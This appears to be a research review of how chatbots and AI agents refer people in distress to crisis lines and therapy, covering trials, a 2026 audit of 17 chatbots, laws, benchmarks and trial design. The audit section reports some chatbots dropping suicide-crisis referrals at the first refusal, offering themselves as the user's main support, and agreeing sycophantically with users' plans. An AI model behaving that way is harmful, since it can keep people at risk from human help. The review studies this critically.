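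In the other trial, everyone who had not responded to an earlier invitation got texts instead of introductory letters. Participation did not improve, and the researchers stopped the trial early. A reminder was enough for some people who had already asked for a kit, presumably because they wanted to be tested, but those who had ignored an invitation may have needed a reason to take part.

Easy booking seems to have a similar limit. In *Implementation and Evaluation of a Virtual Transitional Care Intervention*, an American health system texted a link offering a video appointment to 29,100 people who had left an emergency department. Only 853 of them (2.9%) opened the link, and 482 (1.7%) requested a visit. Some of the others may have recovered or already had a doctor to see, and the study had no randomised control group. But it shows that people can ignore a simple booking link they did not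 ask for.

A conversational agent might do better than a text message with people who have doubts, since it can ask what their doubts are before offering a link. None of these screening or emergency-department studies compared a conversation with a text message that contained the same information and link.

### Voice agents

Health systems are also interested in agents that telephone patients. Older systems play recorded menus, while newer ones use a language model to hold an open conversation. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, argue that such agents could extend the reach of clinicians who have no time to call everyone, though this is a prediction rather than a trial result. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (2026), a focus-group study, notes that there is still little research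 on using these agents to call patients. As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have tested whether calls from a language-model agent get more people to attend an appointment.

The nearest trial, *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (2025), measured how many automated check-ins patients completed, not whether they followed through on referrals. Patients with an irregular heart rhythm were given seven check-ins, and they completed 75.6% of the first round but only 47.4% of the last. Part of the fall may be due to the researchers replacing many of the later calls with online or text-style surveys. Patients completed 66.9% of the calls and 52.8% of the surveys. But the surveys tended to come later, when interest may have faded anyway, so this difference doesn't prove that people prefer calls.

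Patients who answer automated calls also differ from those who don't. *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* (2026) reports on 6,867 people who received an automated call within three days of leaving hospital. Of those who answered all five questions, 5.0% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 8.4% of those who did not respond. The call may have helped, but people who were already getting worse were probably also less able to answer it. Developers of a voice agent could easily mistake this kind of difference for a benefit of the call.

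### Distress, shame and waiting lists

Vaccination and screening are less demanding than therapy. A parent who books a vaccination has to turn up once and reveal very little, while someone who refers themselves for therapy has to describe their worst feelings, often to a stranger, and return for several sessions. A gain of a few points in vaccinations is therefore a poor guide to how many more people an agent could get into therapy.

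The Limbic studies are more relevant, but everyone who used the chatbot had already found a therapy service's website. A person who has just told a chatbot about their distress may not have decided to look for a therapy service. In the Catalan trials, a text message helped people who had already asked for a kit but not those who had ignored an invitation. An agent may likewise do more for people who have started to seek help than for people who have not.

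Distress can also make the referral harder. In a test of the Limbic chatbot with 32 former patients, 12 found the questions long and potentially overwhelming, and eight found them emotionally difficult. Rollwage and colleagues report that about 97% of real users still answered the additional clinical questions, but this figure excludes anyone who became upset and closed the page before submitting a referral. An agent could reduce the strain by collecting the essential details first and making the harder questions optional, as Limbic does.

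Agents may have an advantage with people who are ashamed to seek help. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, an American online survey, distressed people who wanted to avoid the label of mental illness were more likely to have used a mental health chatbot. The effects were small, and the survey cannot show that these people would accept a referral. But the same wish keeps people away from clinics, so chatbots may reach some people that clinics don't. The comments about the "human-free" chatbot in England also suggest this.

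However, the talking-therapy services still use human therapists, so a private online referral may only postpone embarrassment until the assessment. Gollwitzer and Sheeran cite shame as a leading reason people miss a first psychotherapy appointment. An agent could prepare people by explaining what the clinician will ask, although none of these studies tested that.

Waiting lists are harder to overcome. Almost half of the parents in the Chinese chatbot group consulted a health professional, but only 7.1% booked or vaccinated within the two weeks. Hou and colleagues blame the cost and a shortage of the vaccine most parents wanted, which could take six months or more to get.

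Sin warns that extra referrals for therapy may likewise only move the delay to a later stage. Habicht and colleagues found no significant effect on waiting times, which is reassuring, but they looked at only the first three months after the launch. Patients in Rollwage and colleagues' study waited about 11 weeks for treatment, so many of the extra patients would barely have reached their first session when those three months ended.

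## What general-purpose chatbots do when they refer someone

Many people in distress turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not designed to lead people to a particular service. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of 1,805 American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least once a week to deal with mental health concerns. No published study appears to have tracked how many of these users complete the referrals they get. The evidence is better on what chatbots write when someone refuses a referral.

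### An audit of 2,550 refused referrals

Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, with 150 scripted conversations each. Every conversation opened with one of 15 statements at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. After the tenth refusal, or the first reply without a referral, the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

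The main outcome was persistence, the number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending help. All 2,550 conversations contained a referral, and nearly all the first referrals named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. Average persistence was 9.94 refusals for Gemini 3.7 Flash but only 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight chatbots stopped recommending help at the first refusal at least half of the time.

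The researchers tested two consecutive versions of each of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. The table gives the older version's figure first.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash (3.7, 3.8) | 99.3%, 89.3% | 99.3%, 96.7% |
| GPT Luna (5.6, 6) | 66.0%, 20.7% | 89.3%, 54.7% |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6) | 54.7%, 26.0% | 78.7%, 82.7% |
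| Claude Sonnet (5, 5.5) | 0%, 0% | 36.7%, 35.3% |
| Claude Opus (5, 5.5) | 0%, 0% | 58.7%, 76.0% |

The last column shows how often each chatbot returned to the referral after the user changed the subject. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent chatbot, but it returned to the referral in 76% of conversations, more often than the previous version. DeepSeek V4 Pro also stopped early and returned in only 1.3%. The script moved on as soon as one reply lacked a referral, so a chatbot that pauses for a turn can get the same persistence score as one that gives up.

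A high score doesn't necessarily mean good support either, because Nepal and colleagues counted even a passing mention of a crisis line as a referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always kept recommending help, but it asked about the user's safety in only 2.0% of its replies to refusals, compared with 100% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Chatbots rarely asked why the user was refusing. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, 173 (2.0%) asked what stood in the way, which is the first step in barrier reduction. The most persistent chatbots wrote most of the 8,818 replies, so the 2.0% mainly reflects their behavior. The share is still only about 3% when each chatbot is weighted equally and all replies to refusals are counted. GLM 5.3 asked most often, in 12.2% of its replies.

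Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. When the user told Claude Opus 5 that they would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In the rest of the message, it asked about safety but did not mention outside help again.

Chatbots persisted only somewhat longer in more severe conversations, through an average of 4.3 refusals when the user had stated an intention to act and 3.0 when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. Severity made more difference after the change of subject, when chatbots returned to the referral in 68.4% of the most severe conversations and 40.0% of the least severe.

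### What a scripted user leaves out

The simulated user had no age, history or circumstances, and declined in the same words every time. Real people hesitate, explain themselves or change their minds. In three of the ten scripted refusals, the user said they wanted to keep talking to the chatbot, and in another they called it the only one they could talk to. Such lines almost invite the chatbot to offer itself as support. All the chatbots received the same lines, so the differences between them are still real, but someone who refused because of the cost might have received a different reply.

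Nepal and colleagues also tested the chatbots through a programming interface, without the hidden instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps. Someone using an app might see a helpline link even after the chatbot had stopped mentioning one. The audit therefore describes how the underlying models behave by default, in English, in one month of 2026.

Most importantly, no one seeking help took part in the audit, so it cannot show whether a person would be more likely to call a crisis line after ten recommendations than after one. A chatbot that scores 9.94 might get more people to call, or it might annoy them so much that they close the chat.

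### How persistent an agent should be

The best argument for raising a referral again is that people often change their minds after first refusing. Help negation makes refusal likely among the people in most danger, so an agent that always accepts the first "no" will give up on many of them. In the Koko trial, many users who were not certain they would use a crisis resource later reported using one.

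Suicide-prevention training for laypeople is based on the same view. Programmes such as Question, Persuade, Refer teach people to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage someone at risk to accept help and put them in touch with it. Nepal and colleagues suggest adapting these principles for chatbots. They point out that persuasion in this training is mainly about understanding and solving whatever keeps the person from getting help, and that the aim is to connect the person to help rather than become their main support.

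The case against repeating referrals comes mainly from users. In the crisis survey by Ajmani and colleagues, some of the 53 respondents said that repeated helpline messages frustrated them or made them feel dismissed. One wrote that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had consistently recommended one.

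That zero is less damning than it seems, because only four respondents described active suicidal thoughts. Many of the others had turned to AI after a quarrel, a bereavement or a bad spell of an existing illness. A crisis line can help with these too, but fewer people would think to call one. The researchers also recruited people who had used AI in a crisis, and 79% of them were satisfied with the conversation they described. Someone who called a helpline and never went back to a chatbot would be less likely to answer such a survey.

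An agent can also fail by withdrawing from the conversation. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. The more they revealed, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking. Judd and colleagues warn that people may take this as rejection and become less willing to seek help from anyone. Most of the chatbots in the 2026 audit instead offered to continue in at least 82% of their replies to refusals, but they often dropped the referral.

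Both arguments are compatible with an agent that asks why someone doesn't want to call and then offers something else. The users complained about getting the same message again and again, and the training does not teach people to repeat themselves. The mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed suggested small steps, such as naming people who might be supportive or practising what to say to them. The agent could return to the original referral later, and sooner if the danger seemed greater.

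This is a reasonable design, but no one has shown that it works. Suppose 100 people refuse a referral. If the agent drops the subject, five of them contact a service anyway. If the agent keeps returning to it, eight do, but 20 end the conversation early. Whether persistence does more good than harm depends on what happens to those 20, so a study would have to track them as well as count contacts with the service.

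### Does a chatbot replace human help or lead to it?

A user who gets comfort from a chatbot may feel less need to talk to anyone else. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, argues that this could delay help while symptoms get worse, particularly for adolescents, although it notes a lack of research on young people. But talking to a chatbot could also be practice for a harder conversation with a person. Among the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 20% said they sought professional care afterwards and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have done so anyway.

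*Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) found no overall correlation, among 58 people with significant depression or anxiety, between intentions to use a chatbot for suicidal thoughts and intentions to turn to friends and family as a group, or to professionals. A negative correlation might be expected if chatbots generally replaced human help, and a positive one if they led people to it. Participants were also less inclined to use a chatbot than to turn to people.

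With only 58 participants, though, the study had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so it could easily have missed a modest link. There were also signs that, after adjustment for general tendency to seek help, people more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to turn to friends but more inclined to turn to a partner.

Ueda and colleagues asked about changes in behaviour rather than intentions. Their survey, from October 2025, included 511 AI users who had at some point seen a mental health professional. Of these, 28.4% said they had seen professionals less often since they began using AI for their mental health, and 14.3% said more often. The overall figures hide a large difference between current and former patients:

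| Group | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently seeing a professional (172) | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past (339) | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users (83) | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

The heavy users overlap with the other two groups. Anyone who finished therapy after they started using AI would truthfully answer "less often", even if they stopped because they had recovered, so the table doesn't establish that AI draws former patients away from care. The group now in treatment has a similar problem, because it is more likely to include people who started recently.

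A cross-sectional survey questions people only once, so it cannot show which change came first or what caused it. Someone who loses their health insurance may stop seeing a therapist and turn to a chatbot because it is free, while someone whose depression worsens may use both more. Ueda and colleagues also asked only AI users this question. There is therefore no figure for how many other people cut back on therapy over the same period, so even the direction of any effect is uncertain.

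In the survey, AI users thought better of AI support than other respondents did, but their attitudes towards human counsellors were no different. This counts against the idea that chatbots turn people against professionals.

Secrecy is another concern. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63% of these users had told nobody they were doing so. They may still have told someone about the problem itself. For example, a teenager may tell a friend about feeling low without mentioning the chatbot.

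### Experiments on preferences

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human. In two of their experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had first chosen a human.

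Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This is worrying for referrals, because a conversation about a crisis is very personal.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a trial by Google DeepMind researchers, points the same way, with some complications. Its 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a survey, and a third's had no personal information. Afterwards, people whose chatbot remembered conversations or had no personal information were less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had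 a profile showed no such fall for friends and experts.

Every group used AI, so the trial cannot show that the chatbot caused the fall. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone warier of asking friends for advice. The difference between groups is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people at random. Those whose chatbot had a profile of them ended up about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot had no information about them. A chatbot's design may therefore affect how willing its users are to consult people.

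Some evidence also comes from medical care. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot, and 17% of them used it. Patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice than those without.

All these experiments measured preferences, comfort or intentions. None recorded whether people later saw fewer friends or missed an appointment, and as the first section showed, intentions are a poor guide to behavior. The human partners in the emotional-support experiments were also strangers, so people who preferred an AI to them might not prefer it to a sister or a therapist. The experiments make some substitution plausible, especially after personal conversations, but its effect on care is unknown.

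### Whether people act on a chatbot's advice

Referrals are a form of advice, so it matters whether people follow advice from chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

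Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People were slightly more likely to say so if the chatbot had their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Even among those who rated their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

These figures are much higher than any completion rate for a referral to a new provider, but they measure something easier. The advice could be about anything that came up in the conversation, such as going to bed earlier, which takes less effort than ringing a clinic. There is no separate figure for advice to contact a person or service. The participants were also members of the general public, not people in crisis, and each had only a single conversation.

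The other difficulty is that participants reported their own behaviour. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People readily say they have taken a chatbot's advice even about a hobby, as 59.5% of the control group did. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore more informative than the overall 75%, though it may also reflect the different kinds of advice they received.

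*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real money that gives more reason for caution. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and said how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they chose to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

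The chatbot suggested an amount in only 64% of conversations, and its suggestions varied with the user, so they would not necessarily move the average in one direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people ignore chatbots. A referral has a clear aim, and an agent that kept to it might have more effect. But the experiment does show that people can find an adviser convincing even when it doesn't change what they do on average, so high ratings for a chatbot's advice are not evidence that people follow through on its referrals.

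Some chatbots may drop a referral so quickly because they have a strong tendency to agree, and so treat "No thanks" as a decision to support. In the transcripts from Maier and colleagues' study of donations, the chatbot endorsed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and never openly challenged it. However, nobody has tested this explanation with refused referrals.

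### What companies add to their apps

Companies can show users where to get help without relying on what the model writes. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* explains that users may see a small message such as "Help is available" when the company's systems detect possible distress. Its partner ThroughLine provides helplines for the user's location, and the user can message them with one click.

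This saves users from having to find a number, and it suits people who would rather type than talk. It falls short of a warm handoff because OpenAI does not share conversations with crisis lines. That protects users' privacy, but someone who has already described their situation to the chatbot has to repeat it to the counsellor. An agent could help by drafting a short summary that the user could choose to send.

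The same page answers common worries about crisis lines by explaining that they are free, that callers need not give their names and that many accept text messages. It suggests that people who feel nervous open with "I've never done this before. Can you help?" These answers would probably be more useful in the conversation itself, when someone has just refused a referral, than in a help article they have to find.

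OpenAI gives no figures there for how many people see the message, click on a helpline or reach a counsellor, but the numbers could be large. Ajmani and colleagues cite the company's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. If a feature led one more in every hundred of them to contact a crisis line, crisis lines would need enough staff to answer 12,000 more people.

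A more forceful option is for the chatbot to alert someone else, such as a trusted contact or the emergency services. This could reach people who would never click on a link. But Speaking of Suicide (2025), a suicide-prevention website, argues that far fewer suicidal users would confide in ChatGPT if it notified other people. The Koko trial offers some support for this, since fear of the police was one of the most common objections among its reluctant users.

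An alert that users set up in advance to go to someone they choose should put off fewer people than an alert to the police. It would still need to be easy to change, because the chosen person may be part of the problem. About 40% of the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed had turned to AI because of trouble with someone close to them, and one said their only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with.

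## How to measure an agent's effect on completion

An agent's effect on completion is the share of people who complete a referral with the agent's added step, minus the share of similar people who would complete it without that step. If 22% of people reach a clinic after a planning prompt and 18% of similar people reach it after receiving only the telephone number, the prompt's effect is four percentage points, or one more completed referral for every 25 people.

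A person can't both receive a prompt and not receive it, so measuring the prompt's effect requires a comparison with other people or another time. Most of the difficulty is in making that comparison fair.

A completion rate alone is weak evidence of an agent's effect, because it also depends on who the users are. Among the Lifeline callers in the first section, 66.7% of those referred back to a provider they knew completed the referral, compared with 15.8% of those referred to a new one. Suppose two agents both achieve these rates. If 70% of the first agent's users already have a provider, about 51% of its users will complete a referral. If only 20% of the second agent's users have one, about 26% will. The first agent's overall rate is about twice the second's, although they do equally well with each kind of user.

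Comparing only the people who received a referral can also mislead, because the agent decides who gets one. One agent might refer the 100 users in the most obvious need, of whom 40 complete the referral. Another might refer 500 users, of whom 120 complete it. The second agent's completion rate is lower (24% against 40%), but three times as many of its users reached a service. A fair study would include everyone who met the same condition before the agents began to behave differently, such as everyone whose first message mentioned feeling depressed.

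### Which outcome to count

The possible outcomes run from a message on a screen to better health:

| Outcome | Who records it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Referral shown | The agent's software | Whether the user read it or did anything about it |
| Link tapped | The agent's software | Calls from another phone; people who tap and then close the page |
| Contact reported by the user | The user | People who don't answer; faulty memories and answers meant to please |
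| Contact recorded by the service | The service | Contact with other services; callers it cannot identify |
| Appointment attended | The service | Care elsewhere; whether the appointment did any good |
| Health improved | Questionnaires or health records | Benefits that are too small or slow to detect |

Counting the referrals shown does not distinguish between current chatbots. All 17 chatbots in the audit by Nepal and colleagues would score 100%, whether they stopped raising the referral at the first refusal or continued until the tenth.

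Taps are a better measure, but in the American search-advert study people made only about 15 calls for every 100 clicks. A brighter button might double the taps from curious people without adding any calls.

A referral is complete when a crisis line records a contact from the user or the user attends a clinic appointment. The service's record of either is better evidence than the user's own account, but one service's records miss anyone who went elsewhere, as about a third of the Lifeline callers who found care did. Researchers can miss fewer people by using records from several local services or an insurer's billing records.

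Health is usually a poor main outcome for a trial of an agent, even though better health is the purpose of a referral. Suppose a prompt raises attendance from 40% to 45%, and half of the extra patients recover who otherwise would not have. Recovery then rises by only 2.5 points. If 40% would have recovered without the prompt, a trial would need about 6,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that rise, compared with about 1,500 for the rise in attendance. Large trials should still record health, because follow-up after a crisis may prevent suicide attempts without getting more people into treatment.

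The best main outcome is usually the lowest one in the table that researchers can record for nearly everyone and in the same way in every group. A survey that 95% of participants answer may be more useful than records from a clinic that only half of participants would choose.

### What laws and benchmarks count now

SB 243, California's law on crisis referrals by companion chatbots, also requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning July 1, 2027 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Operators must report how many crisis referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will post the data online.

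The report "shall include only the information listed" and no personal information, so an operator cannot use it to show how many users contacted a crisis line. The law does not stop the operator from publishing that figure elsewhere.

The law's measure is the number of times an operator issued a notification, so repeats presumably count. If 100 users followed the script that Nepal and colleagues used, they would receive nearly 1,100 referrals from Gemini 3.7 Flash before the change of subject and about 100 from Claude Opus 5.5. The larger number would not show that more people got help. A rise from one year to the next would be just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect more users, more distress or more false alarms from the detector.

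Oregon and Washington have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), both also require operators to disclose how many referrals they issued. Oregon's operators must post theirs on a public website by December 31 each year (Oregon Legislature, *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*). Lines for Life, a crisis-line charity, welcomes this as a way to measure the "real-world impact" of the safeguards (*Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*). But the count covers only the referrals that platforms send, so it cannot show whether anyone reached a person.

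As amended in April 2026, another California bill, AB 1988, would require operators to document every credible crisis expression they detect and report on these each year, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Regulators could then compare the number of referrals with the number of crisis expressions detected, but they still would not know how many users followed through.

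California's second chatbot law, Adam's Law, comes closer to addressing completion than the first. As published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it covers platforms that allow children. From July 2027, if an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis line. Independent auditors must later describe how the operator tested whether its safeguards work. A trial that measured completion would be a good test of the crisis-line connection, but the law does not require one.

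Adam's Law also makes it harder to study children. It requires operators to turn off push notifications and lasting conversational memory for children by default (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Most children will not get a notification asking "Did you manage to call?" unless a parent has changed the setting, so researchers will need to rely more on service records.

Benchmarks have a similar limit, because they test what agents write to simulated users. VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, scores replies on five dimensions. One, "guides to human care", gives higher scores to chatbots that name a specific crisis service, encourage contact with other people and address whatever stops the user from seeking help.

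In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked these scores against the judgement of six clinicians, using 90 simulated conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between their consensus and a language model acting as judge was 0.81. The clinicians disagreed most about guidance to human care, where their ratings differed 34% of the time.

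The study shows that people and software can apply the scoring guide fairly consistently, but not that a higher score leads more users to call anyone. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the results carry over to real users. (They all work for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test.) A trial could test this by randomising people to two agents with very different scores and comparing how many reach a service.

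Another benchmark, *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents choose the right service. It gave seven language models a database of 3,971 social services in Indiana and had them help simulated users with needs such as food or housing. The best model chose exactly the right services in 67.5% of 240 conversations. All seven did worse when no service met the user's first preference and the agent had to ask about alternatives.

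A completion rate can look good even when an agent refers many people to the wrong service. If an agent picks the right service 67.5% of the time and 30% of people follow through whichever service it names, about 20% of people reach a service that can help them. The other 10% who follow through may ring, for example, a food bank that doesn't cover their area. Studies should therefore record whether the service could help the person, as well as whether the person made contact.

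### Four ways to make a fair comparison

The most convincing design gives everyone the referral and randomises only the added step. Nobody goes without help for the sake of the study, and the result isolates the effect of the step. This design does not measure the agent's overall effect, because everyone in the study talks to the agent.

The Koko trial used this design. Its software assigned people to groups at sign-up, but only those whose posts the app later flagged entered the trial. This early assignment did not bias the comparison because both groups used an identical app until the flag. If one group had talked to a warmer agent from the start, more of its members might have revealed suicidal thoughts, and the flagged users in the two groups would no longer have been alike. Randomising at the moment of referral avoids this risk.

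This design also assumes that one person's group assignment does not affect another person's outcome, which can be false when appointments are scarce. Suppose a clinic can see 400 new patients, and the study has 1,000 people in each group. Without any added step, 200 from each group would attend. If direct connection moves one group to the front of the queue, 240 of them attend, leaving 160 places for the other group. The trial would show a gain of eight percentage points, although the clinic would still see 400 patients in total.

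Sometimes researchers cannot control who uses an agent, because it is already public. They can then randomise an invitation to use it. Suppose that 50% of invited people use the agent, compared with 10% of the others, and that 22% of the invited group complete a referral, compared with 20% of the others. The invitation raised completion by two points and use of the agent by 40 points. Dividing one by the other gives the effect on people who used the agent because of the invitation:

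2 ÷ 0.40 = 5 percentage points

This calculation assumes that the invitation affects completion only by getting people to use the agent. An invitation that includes "Have you booked your appointment yet?" would break that assumption because it is also a reminder. The calculation also assumes that the invitation puts nobody off the agent, and it is less reliable when few people accept. In the previous section's study of patients' access to a chatbot, only 17% used it. If nobody without access could use it, dividing by 0.17 would make any effect and its margin of error about six times larger.

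In a staggered roll-out, clinics start using the agent at different times, ideally in random order. The clinics still waiting show what would have happened without it. Suppose completion is 30% at every clinic before the launch. Three months later, it is 36% at the clinics with the agent and 33% at the others. The agent's estimated effect is three percentage points, the difference between the two groups. A before-and-after comparison would give six, because it would include the three-point rise that happened without the agent.

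A staggered roll-out suits a health system that plans to adopt the agent everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. It assumes that completion would have followed the same trend at all the clinics without the agent, and that staff don't change how they work while they wait for it. Updates are a particular problem because a new version may give up on referrals sooner, as in the audit by Nepal and colleagues. Clinics that start in September might then get a noticeably different agent from those that started in March.

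Matching sites is the weakest of these designs but often the easiest to arrange. Researchers compare sites that chose the agent with similar sites that did not, as in the study of Limbic's chatbot, and must assume that both groups would have changed equally without it. This assumption is more believable if both groups followed similar trends for at least a year before the launch, and if the agent's sites show no unusual gain in something the agent cannot affect, such as attendance among patients who never saw it. Even then, another change that began at the same time as the agent could explain the difference.

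### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Randomised groups stay comparable only if researchers keep everyone in the group they were assigned to, as an intention-to-treat analysis does. In a trial of an agent, this means counting people who ignored the added step or left the conversation.

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to a planning prompt and 1,000 to a plain referral. In the prompt group, 300 people close the chat when the agent asks when they will call. Of the 700 who stay, 175 (25%) attend an appointment, as do 15 of the 300 who left. In the plain-referral group, 200 people (20%) attend. The prompt looks five percentage points better than the plain referral if only the people who stayed are counted, but it did slightly worse when everyone is included, with 190 people attending compared with 200.

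Like people who accept deposit contracts, those who stayed may have been more motivated to begin with. Researchers can still report how many people answered the prompt, because it helps explain a disappointing result, but this figure should not replace the main comparison.

### Finding out who attended without exposing users

Attendance at a mental health clinic is sensitive information, but researchers can often learn whether a person attended without learning who they are.

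With consented record linkage, users agree in advance that a clinic may report whether they came. The agent's operator sends the clinic each person's name with a study number. The clinic sends the researchers only the study number and "attended" or "did not attend", so the researchers never see the names and the operator never learns who went. This method gives the most complete records, but people who refuse to share their names will be missing from the study and may respond to the agent differently.

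One-time referral codes avoid the use of names. The agent gives each user a random code, the user quotes it when booking, and the service reports which codes people used. But people forget codes, and they may forget them more often in one group than in another. Suppose 20% of people attend in each of two groups, one given a plain referral and the other a direct connection. If the agent passes on the code automatically in the direct-connection group, the service might record it for 90% of those who attend. If people with a plain referral have to quote it themselves, the service might record it for only half. Attendance would then appear to be 18% with a direct connection and 10% with a plain referral, although it is the same in both groups.

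The service can also do the counting. A crisis line could set up a separate phone number for each group and report only the totals, such as 130 calls from one group and 110 from the other. This works for anonymous callers, as long as the extra numbers do not delay anyone's call. But one person who calls five times looks like five people, and the totals cannot show who benefited. Small totals can also identify someone, such as the only 15-year-old caller from a village, so the service should merge or withhold them.

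Koko's users had accepted terms that allowed the company to share their posts for research, and a university board approved the analysis of the anonymous data. But Jaroszewski and colleagues leave open how much users should be told about the possibility that their experience will be varied to test the app. Asking for consent during a crisis could delay help, so it is better to ask at sign-up and to give the referral whether or not the person agrees.

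### Missing answers in the Koko trial

If researchers have to rely on a survey, people who do not answer can matter more than the agent. In the Koko trial, 159 of the 775 people in the treatment group reported using a crisis resource, and 450 did not answer. In the control group, 130 of 805 reported using one, and 478 did not answer. The result depends on what one assumes about the 928 silent people:

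| Assumption about people who did not answer | Treatment | Control | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them used a resource | 20.5% | 16.1% | +4.4 |
| They did the same as those in their group who answered | 48.9% | 39.8% | +9.1 |
| 20% used one in the treatment group and 27% in the control group | 32.1% | 32.2% | About 0 |
| All of them used one in the treatment group and none in the control group | 78.6% | 16.1% | +62 |
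| None of them used one in the treatment group and all in the control group | 20.5% | 75.5% | −55 |

The last two rows show the most extreme results that the data allow, −55 and +62. Neither is plausible, but together they show that we cannot tell from the answers alone even whether the extra messages helped or did harm. Any estimate between these extremes depends on assumptions.

Counting people who didn't answer the survey as non-users gives a smaller gain than counting only those who answered, but the true gain could be smaller still. It would disappear if the rate of seeking help were seven points higher among non-respondents in the control group than among those in the treated group. This could happen if treated users who had not sought help ignored the survey out of embarrassment, having just been asked to "be honest" about it.

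Jaroszewski and colleagues checked whether missing answers had biased their result. People who answered and people who didn't had similar characteristics at the start, although slightly more of those who didn't were at high risk (50.6% compared with 45.8%). The researchers also used the information they had to fill in the missing answers 1,000 times, and the average result hardly changed. This makes a large bias less likely, but the method can correct only for characteristics that the app recorded, which did not include age, sex or location.

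When planning a trial, researchers can calculate the worst possible gain as the gain with nonrespondents counted as non-users, minus the share of the control group that is missing. In the Koko trial, with the same counts otherwise, the worst case would have stayed above zero only if no more than about 35 of the 805 controls had been missing. Surveys of anonymous users rarely have so few missing responses, which is a strong reason to use service records. Where that is impossible, researchers can try hard to reach a random sample of the nonrespondents. Even 100 replies would give a much better idea of what the rest did, if nearly everyone in the sample answered.

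### How many people a trial needs

Trials of planning and referral methods often have to detect small differences. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With 5% significance, a trial of something useless has a 5% chance of appearing to find an effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

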